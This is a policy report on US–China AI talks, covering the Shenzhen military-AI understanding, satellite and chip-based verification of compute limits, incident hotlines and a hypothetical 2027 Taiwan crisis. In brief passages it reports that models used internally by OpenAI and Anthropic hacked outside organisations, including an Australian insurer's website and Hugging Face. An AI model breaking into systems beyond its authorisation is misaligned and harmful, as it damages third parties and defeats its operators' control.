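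The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima one but has much weaker official backing. After Lima in 2024, both governments put one agreed sentence in their official accounts. The Shenzhen understanding rests on an American minister's recollection, and the Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither military decisions nor operations. Its word "involved" is also weaker than Lima's "control", because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

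The chip controls do not appear to have harmed the AI talks. Bessent insisted that the human-control agreement had nothing to do with competition. China also had its own reasons not to retaliate that week. It was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, Xi had gone to the airport to greet Trump in person, and a trade truce and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction were at stake. On the same day, though, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

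This does not prove that the AI talks can survive a crisis. China tends to suspend dialogues over Taiwan, and has usually responded to chip controls in other ways. When Washington tightened the controls in December 2024, Beijing responded within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Nothing that November tested whether the AI dialogue would continue after a large arms sale to Taiwan or another visit like Pelosi's.

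### The exchange due in November

As late as 17 November, neither government had published a date for that month's session of the AI dialogue, and by early December neither had announced that it had taken place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The officials could also have met without announcing it.

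A secret meeting seems the less likely explanation, because Beijing was publicising comparable ones. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi created in May to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on the 19th. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

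## What AI restraint could be checked without cooperation

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. The nuclear record suggests that if they ever do, the checks that need the least help from the other side will last longest in a crisis. How much a government can learn from outside the other country depends on what it is trying to count.

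### Models and missiles

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later listed the differences between AI and nuclear weapons in a column for Arab News. He wrote that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect, while counting algorithms, or working out everything one algorithm can do, is much harder. The line between peaceful nuclear power and weapons is fairly clear, but a model that speeds up research may also help someone kill people. Competing private companies build American AI, whereas Nixon and Brezhnev bargained over missiles that their own governments owned.

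A trained model is also a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A government can destroy a missile in front of inspectors, but if it deletes a model in front of them, it may still have another copy. It can also give a model new abilities through further training after the inspectors leave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that missile verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model are still too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

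Most proposals for AI agreements therefore rely on counting computing hardware. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which cost around $25,000 each and use a lot of electricity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

### Data centres from above

AI chips run so hot that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment outside the building. An analyst can tell a data centre from a warehouse by this equipment, together with a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts the cooling fans in commercial satellite pictures and uses the count to estimate the site's power, and then the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that 80 per cent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

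Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. Analysts inferred that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in an image. By August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the figure between roughly 58,000 and 113,000, not counting uncertainty about which chips are inside. Outsiders could tell that this site respected a cap of 200,000, but they would dispute whether it respected a cap of 100,000.

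Small sites are the main gap in detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The threshold rests on that single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

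A government trying to hide a site could probably conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could work on the seabed, but repairs would be extremely difficult and satellites would probably spot the construction. Hiding a site in ordinary industrial buildings is more practical.

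Satellite images can also indicate how much computing a site could do, but they would look much the same whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 20,000 H100s would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a total well above any legal threshold now in force. At the same rate per chip, Horinger could finish in about six months. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI and could finish in about ten days.

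A hostile turn in US–China relations would not stop satellite imaging, although no agreement between the two countries protects their satellites as SALT I protected American and Soviet ones. It would reduce the other evidence that analysts use with the images. Epoch AI also relies on building permits, air-quality filings and company statements, and on a local government announcement for Horinger. Beijing could stop such announcements quickly, but Washington would find it harder to close the permit files of hundreds of American counties, so Chinese analysts might lose less of this evidence than American ones.

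Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households, and that they use it day and night, unlike most businesses. Utilities have found hidden loads like this before. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared what its lines delivered with what its meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 per cent. But the utility holds the data, so a foreign government would have to steal it, which makes power monitoring mainly a way for a government to police its own companies.

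### Following the chips

A hidden data centre still needs chips, and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Customs records show roughly where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent.

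Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000, or a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators detect 10 per cent of the traffic or 80 per cent. Trade records offer some help, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

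ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first answer and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is only mildly reassuring.

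Chip records would keep much of their value in a crisis, because American prosecutors would continue to pursue smugglers, probably more aggressively. The records would lose that value if China made most of its own chips and kept production figures secret, but this seems unlikely to happen soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

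### Testing models, reading papers and spying

Chinese developers often publish the weights of their best models, so American officials can run those models on their own machines. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, did this with the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, and again with its V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests with unpublished questions and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind.

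The United States can download Chinese models whose weights are published and test them at home, which American inspectors never did with Soviet missiles. These tests cover only models that a company chooses to release, and the results depend on how testers prompt the model. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and little in English. China has a harder time testing the leading American models, because they run on their makers' servers and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. In a crisis, Washington would keep every weight file it had already downloaded, but Beijing could order companies to stop publishing new ones.

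Published research shows which methods a country's scientists are working on, and sometimes how much computing they used, as DeepSeek and Meta have reported for some of their models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing this literature systematically, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its field. This would catch open violations. Secret work leaves no papers, but a sudden stop in publishing can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

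Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and following payments for chips or staff. Governments do more of this when relations are bad, so it is the check least likely to stop. It is also the hardest for outsiders to judge. A 2004 British official review credited the agencies with helping to expose the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan, but found that the government had relied too heavily on thin intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

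### Checks the other side has to allow

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours halting advanced AI, sets out three aims for verification: finding the chips, showing that they are not being used for a large training run, and certifying tests of the resulting models. Outsiders can do part of the first, but the other two need help from the country being observed.

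A developer could declare each large training run, and verifiers could repeat a sample of the work to check that it gives the declared result. One proposal would locate chips by having them reply to a coded signal sent from a known place. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Another proposal would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors could install cameras and look for hidden rooms.

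Estimates of how long verification would take to set up vary with the method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that many mechanisms for finding chips, such as satellite and infrared imagery, could be ready in under a year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the second report, thinks a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort. It doubts that industry alone would reach the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control.

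Parshall estimates that finding small sites hidden behind the meters of larger businesses would in many scenarios take about as many visits as the US workplace-safety agency makes, some 30,000 a year. Those would be American inspectors visiting American firms, whereas the 18 visits a year under New START were to a rival. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably the hardest part.

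Inspections would be the first of these checks to stop in a crisis, for the same reasons as at missile bases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a state only with its consent. Uppsala University (2026) recommends continuous monitoring as the main check, with visits only to investigate anomalies. This is sensible because the equipment would keep running by default, like the test-ban stations, and a large group of chips that stopped reporting would itself be a warning.

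Licences would be much harder to agree on, because a country whose chips ran on licences renewed from abroad would be giving a rival the power to disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

### Does training still need big sites?

Outside checks work best if serious AI training has to happen at a few large sites, as it mostly does for commercial developers. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Companies concentrate computing because chips in one building can exchange data quickly.

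Newer training methods need much less of that exchange because each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated an evader who trains for up to two years and keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration.

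| Operations | Who uses this threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed treaty (a ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | European Union (extra duties) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California (extra duties) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column gives the size of an efficient training run that would produce an equally good model. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the evader trains a small one for longer than is efficient. The $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained efficiently with the computing used for GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Rahman thinks this measure underrates moderately overtrained models, but this one is overtrained about fifty-fold.

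Without a treaty, though, an evader only has to avoid notice from space, so it has no reason to stay so small. By Parshall's figures, a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 8 megawatts, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Rahman finds that larger sites lose much less efficiency. The 100,000 chips would also be fewer than the uncertainty in the number of smuggled chips in China, so chip records could not rule out such sites.

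Nobody has publicly trained a model at that scale over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run so far, which by Rahman's count used about 1/200 of the computing in the last row of the table. For the larger cases, Rahman extrapolates far beyond experiments, and the costs above 10²⁶ operations are especially uncertain. A secret network of 100,000 chips would have only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. Today outside checks can probably show that a rival is not matching the largest American projects, but they cannot show that it is doing nothing.

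That assurance will weaken. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. If this continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four, far too few to pick out from space. The computing used to run models is also spreading out. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many deployments, each too small to detect, could together rival a large one.

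### Limits that could outlast a breakdown

A ban on training runs above a certain size would be poorly suited to voluntary observance, because neither side could see whether the other was complying. The same is true of limits on models that companies use only internally, and of the promises made in Lima and Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. Governments may keep those promises anyway, since few generals want a machine to start a war, but they cannot prove to each other from a distance that they are doing so.

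The best candidate for restraint that a rival could check without cooperation is a cap on the power of any single data centre, or a pause on building larger ones. It resembles Lewis's proposal to count only visible launchers. The Horinger data centre took 20 months to go from cleared land to a working building, so a rival that looked every few months would have plenty of warning. In the repeated-game example, restraint survives a crisis because each side notices violations this quickly.

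Companies could get around such a cap by linking sites with fibre-optic cable, and Rahman mentions one design that joins 23 large data centres. A cap on national totals would cover linked sites, but totals are harder to check. On 3 December Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Better chips would also allow more computing under a power cap. The record for computing at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, so computing per megawatt doubles roughly every two years.

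The bigger obstacle is that the United States would have to give up more than China. In November the Horinger data centre in China had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in the United States, so a cap low enough to restrain China would close American sites, and a higher one would restrain only American companies. Reagan could order the Navy to dismantle a submarine, but a president would probably need a new law to stop a private company from building a larger data centre.

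A pledge not to publish the weights of models that can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon would restrain mostly Chinese developers. It would be easy to check, because the other side could download any published weights and test them. This would require no inspectors or meetings, so checking could continue even if relations broke down completely. A violation would come to light within days, but by then it would be too late to recall the copies.

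## Ways to keep US–China AI talks going through a crisis

If China pledged not to publish dangerous model weights, the United States could check compliance without talking to Beijing. But the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel work only if officials on both sides keep meeting and answering each other, and China has often cut such contacts over Taiwan. Several American research groups published advice on the talks in 2026, and most of their recommendations have precedents in earlier channels.

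### What the proposals ask for

The most cautious proposal is from Brookings. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and describe how they test models and limit the harm those models can do. The talks would start with models that help hackers, models that help build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not bargain, and neither side's conduct would depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, each government already wanted humans in control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

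Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is much more ambitious. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside organisations, and the think tank wants the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. It hoped for five results from the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
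- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a statement by the two presidents

The September agreement included a warning channel and set the month for the next session, but it contained nothing on slowing AI development. Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

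Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses on who would do the work. It argues that in both countries, the people with authority are not the people who know how to test advanced models. According to the paper, the talks would need one or two years to establish expert channels for testing, political supervision and a few narrow measures against risks that both sides already recognise.

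The Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, puts the most emphasis on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The institute also practises unofficial diplomacy. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss how people might lose control of AI.

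Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, who was on that trip, co-wrote the two most detailed designs. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written with Clarissa Koh, covers the warning line. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written with Godek, proposes a standing body to agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. The proposals overlap a good deal, but partly because they come from the same few people in Washington, and Chinese officials have published nothing as detailed.

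### A poll of thirteen experts

To find out which subjects the talks could handle, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did his research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, polled seven former US officials who took part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on both the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress and the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

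Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it. They gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics scored highest: weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

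Thirteen answers are too few to support much. Suppose individual ratings typically differ from their group's average by one point. Even if Kimmel had picked his respondents at random, the average of seven ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, on a scale only four points long. The two groups' averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A few of the twelve topics would probably reach the top by luck.

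Kimmel also recruited people through his own professional connections and referrals rather than at random, and none of the former officials was Chinese. The two groups' experiences differ too, since former officials remember dialogues that collapsed, while people in unofficial dialogues are by definition in ones that are still meeting. Their disagreement is worth knowing about, but the ranking of topics is best treated as a list of suggestions.

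### Trade talks as a home for AI

Bessent runs both the tariff negotiations and the AI dialogue, and the first AI session under Trump was part of the trade consultations. This link to trade probably protects the talks from some crises. China left economic contacts off its list of suspensions in 2022, and in 1999 it returned to the WTO negotiations long before it resumed the human rights dialogue.

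A trade war can now stop the AI talks even without a crisis over Taiwan. The tariff truce ends on 10 January 2027, so a test could come soon. Trade negotiators' job is also to exchange concessions, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn against letting China buy more powerful chips in return for restraining its openly published models. In 1985, Shultz and Gromyko linked negotiations on missiles to negotiations on space weapons, which delayed the INF Treaty for two years.

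Washington left chip controls out of the warning system it offered in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Bessent raised them in the same television interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. He promised "proper chip restrictions" and said American companies had to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported.

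Treasury is also short of the right people. The Asia Society notes that the department has traditionally played little part in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. A sensible compromise would keep the dialogue on the trade negotiators' calendar, where it has some protection, and put the incident channel in a separate office that does not handle tariffs.

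### Presidents and working officials

Presidents are better at starting and restoring talks, as Biden and Xi did in Bali and at Woodside, than at keeping them going. Kimmel argues that a public commitment by the two leaders gives officials political cover to cooperate. But according to the Asia Society, the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration because no agency with its own technical staff and authority over AI was responsible for it.

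Summits also encourage announcements that nobody has to act on. The three-way declaration in Shenzhen promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable. According to Reuters, Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, reviewed their incidents at sea every year without waiting for presidents to meet, including during the worst years of the 1980s.

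The two approaches work together if presidents set up the meetings and then have little to do with them. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. Xinhua reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the US–China relationship. Fixed dates for the AI dialogue would fit well in that plan. Either government would then have to decide to cancel a session, whereas now it can let the talks lapse by not proposing one.

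### An incident channel that people use

The line between the American and Chinese defence ministries has worked at least once in a crisis. Before the 2020 US election, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. The Chinese side wanted to hear from the Americans then, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese ministry refused to talk when the Americans wanted to.

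According to Elmgren and Koh, either side needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on that line, which would be far too slow for an AI system already moving through a foreign network. They want the AI channel to carry regular messages between emergencies. With a daily test message, rather than the hourly ones on the Moscow hotline, each side would learn within a day that the other had stopped answering. If a line goes unused for two years, its trained staff may have moved on by the time someone needs it.

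Warnings about a country's own accidents are better routine messages than notices of major training runs, which Ruhl suggests an agreement modelled on the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement could require. Training-run notices would mainly inform the rival, like the New START notifications that Russia stopped in 2023. Accident warnings protect the sender from retaliation for something it did not intend, and Russia kept sending the launch notices that protected it in the same way. The channel could begin with incidents that are already public, which would give both staffs practice without revealing anything.

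Elmgren and Koh would put the American end in the State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical support from CAISI. The Chinese end could be the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first. But in 2022 it also suspended talks on climate change and drugs, so a civilian host offers only partial protection.

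In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to temporarily stop publishing evaluations, according to the Asia Society. A Chinese counterpart could reasonably wonder whether their contact at CAISI would still be in the job the next month. China has not clearly assigned any agency to evaluate the most advanced models.

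Experts disagree about who attended the 2024 Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say American technical experts met Chinese political officials, while the Asia Society describes generalists on both sides. In either account, engineers from the two governments did not meet each other. Each government could easily improve on this by naming two or three specialists and keeping them in post for several years.

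Those specialists would need to agree on what to report. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers lives or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Under that definition, the OpenAI model that got into an Australian health insurer's website in June would probably not count. This threshold keeps trivial reports off the emergency channel, but it would also leave the channel unused most of the time, so routine reports need a lower threshold. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the discussion around the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider risks to society.

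Kimmel warns that shared words can hide different aims. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats, while an American official hears a promise to protect users. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the SS-19 missile because SALT I left "heavy" undefined. American and Chinese specialists who worked through a few past incidents together would quickly see where their definitions differ.

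### A promise to keep the line open

The simplest proposal is a written commitment to keep the AI channel open whatever else happens. Governments have broken such treaty commitments before. New START required its commission to meet at least twice a year, but Russia called off the session due in November 2022. The US–China maritime talks also rest on a signed agreement, and Beijing cancelled them in August 2022. Godek and Elmgren nevertheless take those talks as their model. The talks have resumed after every break, as they say, but the most recent one lasted 20 months.

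A written rule would still help by keeping the line open by default, so that an official who wanted to close it would need permission from above. Elmgren and Koh recommend provisions for renewal. Renewal should not depend on a fresh agreement, because the deadline might fall during a dispute and the channel would then lapse without anybody deciding to end it. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement avoided this problem by renewing automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice.

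A government can also decide in advance to exempt some contacts from its own sanctions. In 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences exempted its arms-control dialogue with Soviet scientists, which outlasted the wider suspension of exchanges. Beijing could announce that it will not withhold AI warnings as a penalty. It would give up very little, because it could still suspend talks on everything else.

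### Where to meet, and whom to bring

Meeting in a third country spares both governments the embarrassment of hosting the other's officials in a crisis. Blinken and Wang Yi met in Munich two weeks after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, when a visit to Beijing was out of the question. But a host can stop being acceptable to one side. Russia refused to meet in Geneva in 2022 because Switzerland had joined the sanctions over Ukraine. Agreeing on several possible hosts in advance would be safer than relying on one. Video calls, which American and Chinese trade officials already use, would be simpler still.

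The host should provide a venue but not take part in the talks. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to start with only the United States and China, because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas, though they would let others join later.

Unofficial dialogues could help officials more than they do. Tech Policy Press credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with laying some of the groundwork for the Geneva meeting, although it went badly. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and wants officials to spend more time on the sidelines of these dialogues. He also suggests that Washington ask companies and scientists for public comments before official talks, as it did on the new Board of Trade.

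Closer links with government bring the risk that expert exchanges will end when official relations break down. The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories depended on government staff and money, and it did not survive the quarrels of 1999. Experts who brief officials but fund their own meetings can carry on when official talks stop. International Crisis Group raises the possibility of joint crisis simulations within the official defence dialogues. Experts could run similar simulations of an AI incident without either government having to show how it would really react.

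### The case against the talks

Opponents of the talks say Beijing has little reason to give anything up and much to gain from going slowly. While negotiations drag on, Washington may put off measures it would otherwise take, and both governments can look responsible by adding a line to a summit communiqué. Kimmel reports this argument and accepts much of it. There is a precedent in the INF talks of 1981–83, which Moscow used mainly to encourage opposition to new American missiles in Western Europe.

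Stalling works only if the other side waits, and NATO instead deployed its missiles on schedule. In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi. The administration held back from restricting Chinese open models, but according to the Center for American Progress it did so under pressure from American technology companies. The talks do not seem to have delayed any American measure so far, but they could later, particularly if a president badly wanted a successful summit.

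Talks also provide information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue is how Washington learns where Chinese AI is going. She added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that remark would have good reason to share less in the talks.

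The second objection is that nobody can enforce the agreements. In 2015 Xi and Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. This criticism applies strongly to any promise about how a government will use AI. It applies much less to an incident channel, since a government that fails to send a warning leaves its rival guessing and may suffer for it.

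*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommends talking but signing nothing. It cites two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main naval powers' battleships, but Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, after the others had spent years building their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built an enormous weapons programme, without the knowledge of the countries that complied. R Street thinks AI carries both dangers, because it has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage and an honest research programme looks just like a dishonest one.

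The two cases are less alike than R Street suggests. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936 and the other navies had time to prepare. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, for its own reasons and before the convention existed, so it is hard to blame the treaty for American restraint. The Soviet programme does show the danger of relying on a ban without inspections. For AI, large data centres that satellites can see are a rough equivalent of tonnage, though only for the biggest projects.

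R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, so it mostly accepts what Trump and Xi have agreed, but it worries that talks will drift into binding limits. Some supporters of the talks do want that. The Center for American Progress hopes to discuss slowing development, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. But any binding treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, a requirement that has been very effective at holding treaties back.

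Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, fears that the talks will drift towards global governance. There is some precedent for this, since Washington and Moscow worked out much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before offering it to other countries. MacCarthy and Schonander think the AI talks might eventually grow into a wider network of specialists, but insist that it should have no power to regulate. Beijing has set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, where it can pursue global rules outside the talks. A bilateral warning line probably makes it easier for Washington to decline such rules, because it can show that it takes the risks seriously without signing up to them.

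### The Chinese case against the talks

Many people in China suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding their country back. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing safety with a geopolitical blockade, and that Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power or pause training as covert containment. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze. China has refused nuclear talks on the same grounds while building more warheads.

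Before the September meeting, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that many observers took as official signals. The talks must separate genuine threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington must show that its rules bind its own companies, of which CCTV named Anthropic. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington already restricts American models more than Chinese ones. In June, Washington used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, while its framework for reviewing new models exempts Chinese ones with published weights. However, the administration keeps that framework secret, so Beijing cannot confirm this.

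China also objects to the idea of crisis management. The Chinese view, according to China-US Focus, is that Washington provokes a crisis and then wants help containing it, when it should avoid the provocation. This objection makes sense for naval patrols near the Chinese coast, but less sense for AI accidents, which can start in either country and which neither wants. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh, so its government does treat them as a domestic danger.

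American officials cannot remove the suspicion while also saying, as Bessent does, that the United States must stay ahead. They could avoid confirming it by leaving chips and open models out of the safety talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. They could also start with a frank account of an American failure, which would be more convincing than asking China to admit one. The Center for American Progress suggests a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

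### A hypothetical Taiwan crisis in 2027

Suppose that in April 2027 Washington approves its largest arms sale yet to Taiwan and the Speaker of the House visits the island. China responds with two weeks of live-fire exercises in the waters around it, but American and Chinese forces do not fire on each other. The forecasts below for this scenario are guesses based on a small number of earlier crises.

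| Part | First week | A year later | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military talks | Cancelled | Probably still cancelled | August 2022 |
| AI dialogue, if Beijing treats it as a security matter | Suspended | Probably still suspended | Arms-control consultations, 2024 |
| AI dialogue, if Beijing treats it as trade | Postponed | Probably meeting | WTO talks, 1999 |
| Incident channel with duty officers and daily tests | Probably open | Probably open | US–Russian launch notices, 2023 |
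| Incident channel that depends on calls between senior officials | Probably silent | Uncertain | Defence ministry line, 2023 |
| Unofficial dialogues | Next meeting moves or slips | Probably meeting | Brookings–Tsinghua, 2022 |
| Satellite counts of data centres | Continue | Continue | US–Russian monitoring since 2022 |

In a crisis, China's Foreign Ministry would probably publish a list of suspended talks within days, as it did after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. Military contacts would come first. The AI dialogue could well join them, because China has tended to cut talks that Washington wants more than Beijing does, and the United States proposed the warning system. Congress might also press Trump to call off the talks himself.

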